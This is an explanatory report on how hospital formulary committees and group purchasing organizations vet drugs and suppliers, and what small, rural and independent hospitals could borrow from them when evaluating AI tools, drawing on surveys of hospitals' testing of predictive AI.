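# Vetting AI for Under-Resourced Organizations: Lessons from Drug Formularies and Group Purchasing

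## Why small organizations rely on others to vet drugs and AI systems

Many organizations use complex products that they cannot evaluate. A rural hospital cannot run its own drug trials, and a small school district may have no one who can judge whether a tutoring program does what its seller promises. These organizations depend on vetting intermediaries, which evaluate products for the organizations that will use them. American medicine has used such intermediaries for drugs for decades. Hospitals, clinics, schools and local governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence, and the best evidence on vetting both drugs and AI comes from health care.

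In a June 2026 interview with Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, William Walders described a clinic in Oklahoma that needs an ultrasound machine and is offered one with built-in AI. Walders is the chief digital and information officer of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals and had just launched a voluntary certification for their use of AI. The commission's staff had first thought of prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI governance group, but then remembered the places where the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler and sometimes draws blood. A clinic like that can't provide seven specialists to examine the radiology side of one device, but it still has to decide whether to buy it.

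Funding for AI in rural care is arriving faster than the ability to judge how to spend it. Zionts and Tahir (2026) reported in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that states are putting part of the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program into AI for rural care, although several reports contend that little evidence shows AI improves access or health in rural areas. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, told them that AI already saves clinicians time and reduces burnout. Both can be true, because a hospital notices when its doctors finish their notes earlier but is much less likely to notice if an image-reading tool misses one tumor in ten.

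### Approval and selection

A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a product. The buyer must decide whether that product is better than the alternatives for its patients at the price offered. *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?* (Parrish, 2018) describes a formulary, the maintained list of drugs that a hospital or health plan will use or cover, as a subset of the drugs that the FDA has approved. If the FDA has approved six drugs for the same condition, the hospital still has to choose among them.

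The evidence behind an approval often isn't enough to choose between drugs either. A trial against a placebo can show that a drug works, but not whether it works better than the one already in use. Parrish notes a long-standing concern that too little comparative research exists for experts to select drugs on scientific grounds. So whoever selects the drugs has to make comparisons that the regulator didn't, often between drugs that nobody has tested side by side.

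The right choice also varies from buyer to buyer. Parrish explains that a manufacturer might give a health system free supplies of an oral antibiotic in return for using the intravenous form on its wards, while charging the same system full wholesale price for its nursing home patients. The drug could then be a sensible choice on the wards but a poor one in the nursing home. Even if the ultrasound machine could legally be sold, the Oklahoma clinic would still need to find out whether a cheaper machine without AI would do as well, and whether anyone on the staff could tell when the AI was wrong.

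### Who selects drugs

In a hospital, the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, also called the formulary committee, vets drugs. Ciccarello, Billstein Leber and colleagues (2021) describe its role in *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System*, written for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists. It is a committee of the medical staff whose voting members may include physicians, other prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and administrators. They choose the drugs that are most appropriate, safe and cost-effective for a given patient population and set policies for using them. The hospital's prescribers and patients rely on the committee, though most patients have presumably never heard of it. Drug lists date back to the military in the Revolutionary War, but the committee became a standard part of hospitals in 1965, when the Joint Commission's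 predecessor began requiring an active one for accreditation.

A group purchasing organization (GPO) is a company that negotiates contracts under which its member hospitals may buy from suppliers. A small hospital gets prices it couldn't obtain alone and avoids negotiating for thousands of items itself. The GPO chooses the suppliers and agrees on terms with them, but the hospital's own committee still decides which drugs its doctors use. Suppliers pay the GPO an administrative fee, usually a percentage of what members buy.

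Insurers and employers, who pay for drugs patients pick up at a pharmacy, rely on pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs), companies that run drug coverage for them. Many PBMs have formulary committees much like a hospital's, according to Parrish, but their lists determine payment, so a patient whose doctor prescribes a drug that isn't on the list may pay a higher copay or the full price. PBMs also negotiate rebates, money that a manufacturer pays back after the sale, often in return for a favorable place on the list.

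### How many hospitals test AI on their own data

Hospitals have used AI tools for years without intermediaries as well established as those that vet drugs, and surveys show that many hospitals don't evaluate the tools themselves. Paige Nong and colleagues published baseline figures from a 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's summary, about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, which use patient records to forecast events such as falls or readmissions. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own tools, earned higher margins or belonged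 to a health system.

Testing was more common overall in the next round of the same survey, which the American Hospital Association (AHA) ran from April to September 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. Among users, the share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on their own data rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%. Including hospitals that tested only some or a few models raises the 2024 figures to 82% and 74%. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested for bias.

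The averages hide a large split between types of hospital. The table gives 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues, who don't say which measure they used to compare testing by hospital type. The values fit the stricter measure, testing of all or most models.

| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Of users: tested for accuracy | Of users: tested for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
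| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |

The main difference between hospitals that test predictive AI and those that don't is whether they belong to a health system. Size matters less than one might expect. The gap between system members and independent hospitals is also growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The small drop could easily be noise, since only about 170 independent hospitals in the sample used predictive AI, but there is no sign that they improved as system members did.

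One plausible explanation is that system members have already delegated vetting to a central team, which can test a model once for twenty hospitals. In the same survey, a quarter of hospitals reported four separate parties accountable for evaluating predictive AI, which seems unlikely at a hospital where one person both runs operations and looks after the boiler. These comparisons are unadjusted, though, and the small, rural and independent categories overlap, so the effect of system membership can't be isolated. The question also let respondents count tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a 20-bed member hospital could truthfully answer yes because of tests at the flagship hospital 200 miles away. The 76% therefore probably overstates how many hospitals have had a model tested on their own patients.

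Independent hospitals are also less likely to build their own AI. In 2024, 23% of those using predictive AI had developed any of it themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals that belonged to a system, and 82% used models from the company that supplied their health record software. Unless someone else vets those models, the hospitals are relying on the seller's own vetting.

Since then, adoption has far outpaced the testing data. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used some AI. Generative AI, which produces new text such as a draft of a visit note, was used by 77%, and predictive AI by 69%. The predictive figure includes tools outside the health record, so it isn't comparable with the 71% for 2024. The share of hospitals using generative tools inside the health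 record rose from 31.5% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025.

Independent hospitals still trailed in 2025, by 24 percentage points in predictive AI use and 16 in generative AI use, after adjustment for other characteristics. Critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote, were 8 points less likely to use predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found no statistically significant gap for generative AI. On its 2025 survey form, AHA asks hospitals what share of their generative tools they have evaluated on their own data, but Richwine and colleagues report only on adoption and sources. The 2024 figures on predictive models therefore remain the best guide to whether small hospitals test the AI they use.

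Hospitals that vet their predictive models most thoroughly may not be the first to adopt generative AI. Using 2024 data, Everson and colleagues counted how many of three practices hospitals followed for predictive models: testing most or all of them for accuracy, testing them for bias, and monitoring them after launch. Of hospitals that did just one, 61% already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to use it within a year. Hospitals that did none were the slowest to adopt it, so less vetting did not always go with faster adoption. Still, Everson and colleagues conclude that some hospitals adopt these tools without complete safeguards.

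### What a member hands over

An organization that relies on a reviewer usually can't check the reviewer's work, because if it could, it would have little need for the reviewer. This is the basic difficulty with delegation, even when the reviewer is good.

A reviewer's competence is the hardest quality to judge from outside. Parrish recounts interviews from a 1980 study of superior hospital formularies, in which pharmacy directors and committee chairs attributed success to leadership, integrity and mutual respect, none of which shows up in a committee's charter. In a 1982 study of Ohio hospitals, Parrish found signs that having a formulary helped hospitals avoid ineffective drugs, but could not tell what difference the committees' procedures made. If a researcher studying the question could not tell, a clinic manager has little chance of judging a reviewer's competence from its website.

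Incentives are easier to check than clinical judgments, provided somebody discloses them, because understanding who owns whom doesn't require knowledge of pharmacology. In the 1990s, the drug manufacturers Merck and Eli Lilly bought pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) to shift sales toward their own brands. An employer that used one of those PBMs was getting its drug list from a subsidiary of a drug manufacturer.

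A skilled and honest reviewer can still be of no use to a particular hospital if it tested the product only at large urban hospitals, looked only at products its biggest members asked about, or never signed up the independent hospitals that need it most. Delegation also makes mistakes more widespread, because a reviewer's error can affect patients at every member that trusted it, not just those at one hospital.

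Even a flawed outside reviewer is worth having if it guides the Oklahoma clinic better than the sales brochure, which the clinic would realistically rely on otherwise.

### Where AI systems differ from drugs

The FDA has normally approved a new drug before a formulary committee considers it, but only some AI products have been through FDA review when a hospital considers them. In a February 2026 letter to the federal health department, AHA pointed out that FDA rules require testing before sale for AI software that counts as a medical device. Software for scheduling, billing or note-taking generally doesn't count, and note-taking from recorded visits was the most common use of AI in the 2025 survey, at 73% of hospitals. For tools like these, the buyer's review may be the first independent one. Formulary committees offer a modest precedent, since Ciccarello and colleagues advise that hospitals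 may need policies for reviewing products the FDA has not approved, such as herbal supplements.

A drug's chemistry also stays the same after a committee reviews it, while a software company can change its product with an update. Even an unchanged model can perform differently as patients and record-keeping change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose accuracy score moved between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also describes a voice-based monitoring system that achieved 94% completion on questions about daily activities but under 10% on questions about treatments, so an evaluation of one use would have misled anyone who bought it for the other.

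An AI system's performance also depends on where it is used. Epic, the leading US vendor of health record software, sold a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, the model scored 0.63 on that same scale when outside researchers tested it on other patients, far below its advertised performance. Another hospital's review is therefore a less reliable guide to an AI system than to most drugs.

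Hospitals can rely on outside reviews for most drugs, but antibiotics also need local review because the bacteria differ from one hospital to the next. Parrish describes committees choosing antibiotics based on local infection patterns as well as the general literature on each drug. National reviewers can establish which bacteria an antibiotic kills, but someone at the hospital has to find out which ones are growing on its wards. AI models are much like antibiotics in this respect, so vetting them for small organizations probably has to be divided in a similar way. The local part is the one the Oklahoma clinic is least equipped to do.

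## How a formulary committee reviews a drug

A formulary committee usually reviews a drug because a doctor has requested it. A pharmacist writes a review of the evidence, specialists comment, and the committee votes on whether doctors may use the drug and under what conditions. A small hospital can use another organization's review of the trials, but it must judge for itself whether its one night nurse has time to monitor an infusion.

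### The request

Ciccarello and colleagues advise that the clinician who wants a drug complete the application without help from the manufacturer's representative. The *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* allows any clinician at UCSF Health, the University of California, San Francisco's hospital system, to request a drug but bars drug company representatives from doing so. The request must name a clinician who will champion it and must reach the committee at least two weeks before its monthly meeting. The chair and secretary can decline to review it if there is too little clinical evidence.

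Whoever writes the request chooses the use and the patients that the committee will consider, and a sales representative would naturally choose the ones with the most favorable trial results. Barring representatives from applying doesn't remove their influence. Collao, Smith and Barber (2013), in *Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals*, interviewed staff at seven large urban hospitals in 2008. Every applicant and pharmacist interviewed mentioned company representatives as a source of scientific articles. One committee member called the evidence in applications "very weak", and some pharmacists said that doctors occasionally wrote only "because I need it".

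### The monograph and the manufacturer's dossier

The committee works from a written review of the drug, called a monograph. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend a standard format in which the writer cites a source for each factual statement and labels opinions as opinions. Cleveland Clinic's *Keys to Developing a System-Wide Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee* describes monographs that cover how the body absorbs and clears the drug, how well it works, its safety, its cost, and any special risk program that the FDA requires. The writer may also recommend whether to list the drug, what restrictions to set, and what training staff would need. A drug that closely resembles ones already on the formulary can have a shorter monograph if the committee or its experts agree that it is equivalent.

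The decision should rest mainly on randomized trials and analyses that pool several of them. Where trials are missing, observational studies, case reports, expert opinion and the hospital's own records can fill in. The section on cost has to cover more than the purchase price, because a drug that is cheap per vial can be expensive if a nurse must watch the patient for four hours afterward. When two drugs are equally effective and safe, the writer can simply compare total costs. When the better drug costs more, someone has to decide whether the benefit is worth the money, and Ciccarello and colleagues point out that no standard exists for what is reasonable. Few committees attempt a formal cost-effectiveness analysis, which is complex and needs strong data.

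Whoever writes the monograph has a great deal of influence over the vote. In *A Comparison of Major Factors that Affect Hospital Formulary Decision-Making*, Spence (2018) asked three groups of prescribers on the committee at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas what mattered most in their decisions. All three put the pharmacy staff's evaluation of the evidence first.

The manufacturer's dossier covers many of the same topics. The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy (AMCP), a professional body for pharmacists who manage drug coverage, publishes the usual US template for these dossiers, the AMCP Format. AMCP (2024) published version 5.0 in April 2024. That version has sections for clinical evidence and economic models, and appendices for digital therapeutics (treatments delivered through software). It also includes a sample letter for requesting a dossier and a template for the monograph that a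 health plan's staff would write. In March 2026 AMCP (2026) asked for comments on parts of version 6.0, with the final text scheduled for October.

A standard template makes dossiers easier to compare, but it doesn't make them independent. AMCP describes the format as guidance rather than a mandate and leaves manufacturers the final say over how they communicate their information, so an accurate dossier can still leave out a trial that found no benefit. An independent reviewer does a new literature search and decides which studies to include. The economic model needs similar care because its assumptions about staff time or length of stay may not hold at a particular hospital. Ciccarello and colleagues advise committees that use dossiers to do so with "the utmost caution". Dossiers are still worth requesting because the company may hold data that nobody else has.

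### Specialist advice and the vote

UCSF's committee has eight subcommittees, including ones for cancer drugs, antibiotics and children's medicines. A specialist can say whether the patients in a trial resemble the ones on the ward, and whether colleagues will follow a restriction. But specialists are often the people who want the drug. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend that expert panels advise the committee, which then makes the decision.

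At UCSF, the physician championing a request and any recused members leave before the committee deliberates. Members then vote electronically over at least three days. A motion needs approval from only a third of the 15 voting members, so about five votes can put a drug on the formulary. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend roll-call votes, for transparency, and a way to appeal.

### Restrictions, exceptions and class reviews

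A committee that has doubts about a drug can still approve it with restrictions. It can require that patients meet set criteria, or let only certain specialists order the drug, as many hospitals do with chemotherapy. It can also limit a drug to places with the right equipment and staff. Neuromuscular blockers, for example, paralyze the muscles and can stop a patient's breathing, so they belong in operating rooms and intensive care. UCSF treats a restricted drug used outside its criteria as if it were not on the formulary.

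Restrictions work best when doctors see them while prescribing, so Ciccarello and colleagues want them built into the electronic health record. Committees can also authorize pharmacists to replace an unlisted drug with a listed equivalent without calling the doctor, as long as the doctor can opt out.

Some patients will need a drug that isn't listed, perhaps because they are allergic to the listed one or because it has failed, so every formulary needs an exception route. If the route is too hard to use, patients go without treatment, but if it's too easy, the formulary no longer limits what doctors prescribe. Collao and colleagues found an example of an easy route in Chile, where a chief pharmacist reported eight formal applications to the committee in 2007 and more than 2,000 "exceptional purchases". Doctors could get an unlisted drug within a day by filling in a form, and the medical managers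 who handled the forms rarely refused. Once the requests for a drug became a burden, the committees tended to add it to the formulary without discussing the evidence. Committees therefore have reason to count exceptions. Ciccarello and colleagues want them to look at trends as well, since a steady stream of requests for one drug may mean that the formulary has a gap or that doctors are avoiding review.

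A hospital that reviews drugs one at a time can end up with five similar drugs, each of which looked reasonable when requested. In a class review, the committee compares all the drugs of one type, whether listed or not, using new studies and the hospital's own data. It may then drop duplicates or change restrictions. Between class reviews, the committee may add an addendum to a drug's monograph when new evidence appears, and it may do a fast review after a serious safety warning or when a new drug treats an otherwise untreatable disease. Many committees also check how doctors are using a new drug 6 to 12 months after listing it.

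### One drug through the 48 questions

A committee can follow all these steps and still ask poor questions. Schiff, Galanter and colleagues had chaired or served on several formulary committees and thought the discussions were often subjective and incomplete. Their paper, *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* (2012), presents a checklist of 48 questions in six domains. They collected questions that came up at two US public teaching hospitals and refined them over two years. Two committee chairs led the work, and the team included pharmacists, economists and a former drug sales representative.

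Suppose a doctor at a county hospital asks for a new diabetes pill for 60 clinic patients. The hospital's formulary covers its clinics as well as its wards. The table lists the main question in each domain and what a pharmacist might find. The pill and its figures are invented.

| Domain | Main question | Findings on the new pill |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Is there a compelling need to add it? | Diabetes is common locally, but the formulary already has three cheap drugs for it |
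| Efficacy | What evidence supports the claims? | In two 26-week trials against placebo, it lowered a standard measure of average blood sugar by 0.8 points |
| Safety | What safety issues need attention? | It can raise potassium, so patients need monthly blood tests; nobody in the trials took it for more than six months |
| Misuse | Could doctors overuse or misuse it? | The company advertises it heavily, and some doctors elsewhere prescribe it for weight loss |
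| Cost | Can the hospital justify the cost? | $450 a month, against $10 for the usual drug |
| Decision process | How good are the committee's information and procedure? | So far the committee has only the company's dossier; a trial against the usual drug will report in eight months |

The pill looks like an easy addition to the formulary, based on the dossier alone. The FDA has approved it, and both trials were well run and found the effect the company was looking for.

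The first problem is that the trials measured blood sugar, a surrogate outcome, meaning a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Lower blood sugar should mean fewer heart attacks and less kidney failure, but the trials didn't count those, so the committee has to guess whether the pill prevents them. Surrogates have misled doctors before. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to increase deaths.

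Next, the pharmacist looks at who was in the trials. The average participant was 54, and the company excluded anyone with reduced kidney function. Of the 60 patients the doctor has in mind, 40 have reduced kidney function. The trials therefore offer little guidance for those 40, who are also the most likely to develop dangerously high potassium. If the committee lists the pill at all, it has reason to restrict it to the other 20.

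The missing comparison is the most serious problem. Suppose the usual $10 drug lowered blood sugar by a full point in its own trials. That wouldn't show that it works better than the new pill, because patients in those older trials may have started with higher blood sugar, which leaves more room for it to fall. The committee can't tell whether the new pill is better, worse or the same, but it does know that treating all 60 patients with it would cost an extra $316,800 a year.

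A reasonable verdict is to leave the pill off the formulary for now, allow it by exception for patients who can't take any of the three listed drugs, and review it again when results from the comparison trial are available. The verdict could have been different if a trial in patients with kidney disease had shown that the pill prevented one more stroke than the usual drug for every 50 patients treated for three years. The committee would still have to make a hard decision about whether to spend about $790,000 per stroke prevented, but it would have evidence on the right patients and the right outcome.

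A committee couldn't go through all 48 questions on the checklist for every drug in a meeting. UCSF's committee meets for 85 minutes a month, which would leave less than two minutes per question even if it considered only one drug. Schiff and colleagues expect the pharmacist who writes the monograph to answer many of the questions beforehand. They also suggest using the checklist to train new members, or to review recorded meetings and count how many of the key questions came up. They hadn't systematically tested whether it changes decisions or patients' health. An earlier version became an appendix to version 3.0 of the AMCP Format, so at least one large professional body thought it useful.

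### Who has to prove what

The checklist depends on the rule that whoever wants a drug added must show that it is safer, more effective or otherwise better than what the hospital already has. The opposite approach is to include every approved drug unless somebody finds a reason not to. Schiff and colleagues favor the first rule, arguing that without such evidence a hospital shouldn't expose patients to an expensive new drug whose risks are poorly understood.

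The argument for a skeptical committee is that manufacturers already have a legal and ethical duty to produce evidence, and that skepticism offsets the advertising, patient demands and lack of time that push doctors toward using a drug. This responds to the complaint that such a committee is biased against new drugs and their manufacturers.

This answer works better against manufacturers than against doctors. In *Investigating physicians' views on non-formulary prescribing* (2023), one physician complained that the committee wanted proof of efficacy for drugs that hundreds of millions of people already take, adding "I am not the pharmaceutical company here". The complaint seems fair, because the company decided to test its pill against a placebo, but the doctor who requests the pill has to answer for the missing comparison, and the patient who might have benefited also bears the consequences.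 Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist could keep valuable drugs off formularies.

The harm from a mistaken rejection depends on the alternatives. Mistakenly rejecting the diabetes pill does most patients little harm, because three other drugs are available and the rest can request an exception. Mistakenly rejecting the first drug to treat a fatal disease could lead to deaths, and demanding comparisons with drugs that don't exist would make little sense. The rule probably works best as a default that the committee relaxes as the alternatives get worse.

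### What researchers found in real committees

*Drug formulary decision-making* (Schiff, Tripathi et al., 2019) analyzes a year of recorded and transcribed discussions at three committees, covering 24 new drugs over 26 meetings. The researchers divided the discussions into 1,093 segments and sorted them into seven topics. Six match the checklist's domains, and the seventh is how the hospital would use the drug. Efficacy took up the most discussion, followed by need, practical arrangements and cost. All three committees spent about half as much time on safety as on efficacy, and substantially less on safety than on practical arrangements.

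They may still have considered safety carefully, since a good monograph can settle a safety question before the meeting and time spent talking is a crude measure of care. Time spent on practical arrangements is also useful, because an outside reviewer can't do that part. The more worrying finding is that the discussions followed no systematic approach. They varied from drug to drug and sometimes turned to side issues that a member raised, so a drug's chances may have depended partly on which members attended.

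Formulary committees in Ontario were mainly short of time and training. *Management of Hospital Formularies in Ontario* (Burke, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2011 survey of the committees of all ten hospital corporations in one region, which had 23 sites and 3,566 beds in total. Together the committees completed about 58 drug reviews a year, which took 1,644 hours, or 0.84 of a full-time job. That is about 28 hours per review, including meetings. Burke and colleagues call the total conservative because it leaves out some time that members volunteered.

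The ten committees' reviews took less than one full-time job for the whole region, which suggests that saving time isn't the best argument for sharing them. The problem is that the work was spread thinly. Each committee averaged about four weeks of one person's time per year, divided among members who mostly had other jobs. Seven committees had no dedicated staff to gather and summarize evidence, and only four regularly searched the literature themselves. The committees also repeated each other's work. During 2010 and 2011, four reviewed the blood thinner dabigatran for the same heart condition, and five reviewed another, rivaroxaban, for patients having orthopedic surgery.

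The weakest skill was economics, in which only six of the 28 committee members who answered had any training. Nineteen said their committee lacked the clinical and economic expertise to make a fully informed decision on every request. A review of 31 earlier committee studies in the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive also found that committees cited purchase price more often than cost-effectiveness.

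Nearly 90% of the Ontario members supported central review, even though it would take some control away from them. They also worried that a central body would overlook local needs, treat small sites unfairly, or fail to win doctors' cooperation. More than half of the respondents were pharmacists, who already did 70% of the review work, so doctors may not share their enthusiasm.

The Chilean study is the clearest warning for small organizations. Committee members told Collao and colleagues that they couldn't offer an authoritative opinion on drugs outside their own specialty, so they didn't feel able to challenge the specialist requesting the drug. Discussion moved to cost, the one subject everyone could speak about. A committee like this has the outward features of a review, including a form, a meeting and a decision, but nobody tests the claim that the drug works. Only 16 of the 41 doctors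 interviewed knew that a committee had a role in choosing drugs.

Half of the 14 invited hospitals declined to take part, and the researchers suspected that hospitals with weaker committees were underrepresented. Their survey of 83 public hospitals also suggests that smaller hospitals would struggle to run the procedure well. Of the smaller, less specialized hospitals, 89% had a committee, but only 48% had a pharmacist in charge of the pharmacy. National policy required the committees, and the health ministry checked whether they existed but didn't evaluate how they worked.

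Better staffing would help with much of this, but committees would still lack evidence that nobody has collected. *Priority-Setting and Values* (2025) found that members of the Danish Medicines Council, a national body that recommends new drugs, cared most about how well a drug worked. The data were often too poor to show this, and in those cases factors such as patients' ages and the rarity of the disease influenced their recommendations.

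### Borrowing expertise

Hospitals that belong to a larger system can share a committee. Until 2010, each Cleveland Clinic hospital ran its own formulary. The system then created one formulary and one committee, which now serve the main campus and 11 regional hospitals. Specialty panels meet every quarter, review the monographs and make recommendations to the central committee. A main-campus physician and a regional physician co-chair each panel, and the chairs of the regional hospitals' committees sit on the central committee. This gives the smaller hospitals a say in decisions they couldn't research themselves.

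Cleveland Clinic's main campus and regional hospitals already had 80% of the items on their old formularies in common, which made merging them easier. The system spread the major changes over several years. A review now takes three to six months, and the system's formulary director acknowledges that a system may take longer than a single hospital.

The regional hospitals can add restrictions or decline to stock a drug their patients don't need, but they can't make exceptions to the central committee's decisions. This makes sense if the main danger is careless use of new drugs, but it works less well for a hospital whose patients need a drug the committee has rejected. Independent hospitals have no system committee to rely on.

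University drug-information services can supply the monograph. The UCSF Medication Outcomes Center's *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee* page describes a service that prepares monographs for committees, appraises trials and safety data, compares alternatives and estimates the effect on budgets. The University of Illinois at Chicago has a similar group, which contributed to the 48-question checklist. The committee still votes, sets restrictions and works out its own costs. It also has to check whether the monograph was written for a different kind of hospital, because a budget estimate for a large teaching hospital with its own infusion center may be badly wrong for one with 20 beds.

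Large GPOs, such as Vizient, also supply monographs to their members. This may be the easiest help for a small hospital to get, since it already buys through the GPO. The monographs are generally open only to members, so outsiders cannot easily compare their quality with that of university reviews. The hospital still has to decide whether the drug suits its patients, and it should keep in mind that suppliers pay the GPO's fees.

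The most ambitious arrangement, the Drug Effectiveness Review Project, pools money as well as expertise. It began in 2003, as drug costs were rising sharply. Each US state runs its own Medicaid program, which provides public insurance for people with low incomes, and has to decide which drugs to prefer. Between 12 and 17 state Medicaid agencies pooled funds and commissioned research, according to Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU, 2022). One center at the university coordinated the project and another carried out the reviews, with some of the work going to the University of North Carolina.

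The reviews compared drugs for the same condition, which approval trials often don't do. OHSU's *DERP Reports* says that its researchers conducted them from 2003 to 2018 to federal standards for comparative research, and talked regularly with the state officials who would use them. That contact matters because even an excellent review can answer a question that no buyer has. The project later concentrated on specialty and high-cost drugs, and in 2020 the Center for Evidence-based Policy, which runs it, gave members 47 evidence reports. Member states have full control over the research, according to the center's latest annual report (Center for Evidence-based Policy, 2026). A sister project on other Medicaid questions, with 23 states in 2024, lets members vote twice a year on what to study (Center for Evidence-based Policy, 2025).

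A state with a handful of pharmacists can get dozens of reviews for a share of the cost and still influence the choice of topics. Each state makes its own decisions. KFF's *The Use of Oregon's Evidence-Based Reviews for Medicaid Pharmacy Policies* (2005) describes how Washington, Wyoming, Minnesota and North Carolina all drew on the project's reviews but used them differently.

Oregon's rule shows how the same evidence can lead to different lists. Oregon Medicaid prefers drugs that its committee finds more effective or safer, and among similar drugs it prefers the cheaper ones. Doctors generally need advance approval to prescribe the others. If a review concludes that two drugs work equally well, a state that follows this rule will prefer whichever costs it less, and a neighboring state that has negotiated a different price could correctly choose the other.

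## How a group purchasing organization chooses and contracts suppliers

Most hospitals leave much of their price negotiation to GPOs. By the GPO trade association's estimate, 96% to 98% of US hospitals buy through GPO contracts, and the average hospital uses two to four GPOs. The fullest public account of how GPOs choose and contract with suppliers is *Group Purchasing Organizations* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. Its description of the process rests mostly on what the five largest GPOs told GAO staff, who also interviewed hospitals, suppliers and economists.

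### From invitation to award

A GPO begins by inviting suppliers to bid. It posts a calendar of upcoming bids, the minimum requirements and the criteria it will use to compare proposals. One GPO accepted bids only from the original manufacturer or a company with exclusive marketing rights. Another set minimum levels of quality and durability and asked whether the supplier was financially stable enough to stay in business. Four of the five GPOs could skip bidding in limited circumstances, such as a shortage, a request from a few members for a local supplier, or a patented or innovative product.

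The GPO then scores the proposals. One GPO told GAO that it looked at whether the supplier could make enough of the product, any concerns raised in FDA inspections, quality and safety, the source of the raw materials, and whether the bar codes scanned properly. Another scored "total value", which covered quality, price, discounts, rebates, and the administrative fees it expected to collect from the supplier. GPOs pass much of the income from these fees on to their members and owners, which may be why the fees counted as value.

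Committees drawn from the GPO's members consider members' needs, quality and price, then recommend which products to put on contract. They include pharmacists, technical experts, and physicians and nurses who would use the products. GAO doesn't report how members get seats on these committees. A large hospital can presumably spare a pharmacist for meetings more easily than a hospital that has only one, so the committees may know little about how well a product works in a very small hospital.

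In the last phase, the GPO negotiates terms, awards the contracts and hears complaints from losing bidders. One GPO gave them 30 days to file a grievance and promised a detailed reply within 90 days. Most contracts ran for three years.

After the award, members may buy at the contract price, usually through a wholesaler, but they don't have to. Each hospital decides whether it needs the product, which of the contracted suppliers to use, how much to promise to buy, and whether a better price is available elsewhere.

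### What a place on the contract means

A GPO contract involves much less clinical review than a busy manager might assume. In GAO's earlier report, *Group Purchasing Organizations* (2010), all six of the largest GPOs said they offered members clinical evaluation of products, which included organizing committees of members' clinicians. When a GPO assessed new technology, it considered whether the product could offer patients a meaningful benefit over similar products already available to members. A good formulary monograph starts with a fresh literature search, but neither GAO report mentions one for each award. Large GPOs write monographs, but a drug can be on contract without one.

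When a GPO contracts with three makers of infusion pumps, all three have met its minimum requirements and agreed to acceptable terms, but they can't all make the best pump. The invented diabetes pill from the previous section could easily meet the same standard, with FDA approval, a dependable manufacturer, a decent discount and a readable bar code. Even then, the county hospital would not know whether the pill worked better than the $10 drug.

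This matters little for most generic drugs, because hospitals treat two versions of the same generic as interchangeable and compare only price, packaging and supply. It matters more for pumps and even more for AI tools, where two products sold for the same job may perform very differently. A GPO could prevent some misunderstanding with little effort by stating beside each contract who reviewed the product, on what evidence and for which uses.

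### Sole-source awards, commitments and bundles

A GPO can award a contract to one supplier (sole-source), two (dual-source) or several (multi-source). It can also offer members a discount for committing to buy most of their supply of a product from one supplier, or for buying a bundle of products. The table shows the usual trade-offs.

| Term | Price now | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sole-source | Often the lowest, because the winner expects most of the orders | Losing bidders may drop the product, leaving fewer to bid next time |
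| Dual-source | Usually a smaller discount | A second supplier stays in business |
| Multi-source | Sometimes higher | More rivals survive, but none can count on much volume |
| Volume commitment | Lower for members that buy the agreed share | A newcomer has to make up for the discount that members would lose |
| Bundle | Lower across the whole group of products | A company that makes only one of the products struggles to match it |
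| Term of five years or more | Saves the cost of switching | Rivals may wait years for another chance |

All five GPOs in the 2014 report said that most of their contracts had two or more suppliers. All five also used sole-source contracts, which accounted for about 18% of members' spending at one GPO. The evidence on price comes from a few interviews. In 2010, two of the six hospitals and all five suppliers that GAO interviewed said that multi-source contracts had sometimes raised prices.

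Commitments can shut out a rival more thoroughly than their size suggests. Suppose a hospital buys 100 boxes of dressings a year from a supplier that charges $100 a box, or $90 if the hospital buys at least 80. The hospital gets the discount and spends $9,000. A new company then offers a dressing that the nurses prefer, and the hospital would like 30 boxes. The other 70 would now cost the full price, or $7,000, so to keep the hospital's total at $9,000 the new company could charge no more than $66.67 a box, about a quarter less than the old supplier's discounted price. The hospital could buy 20 boxes of the new dressing without losing its discount, but a new company may not survive on a fifth of each customer's orders.

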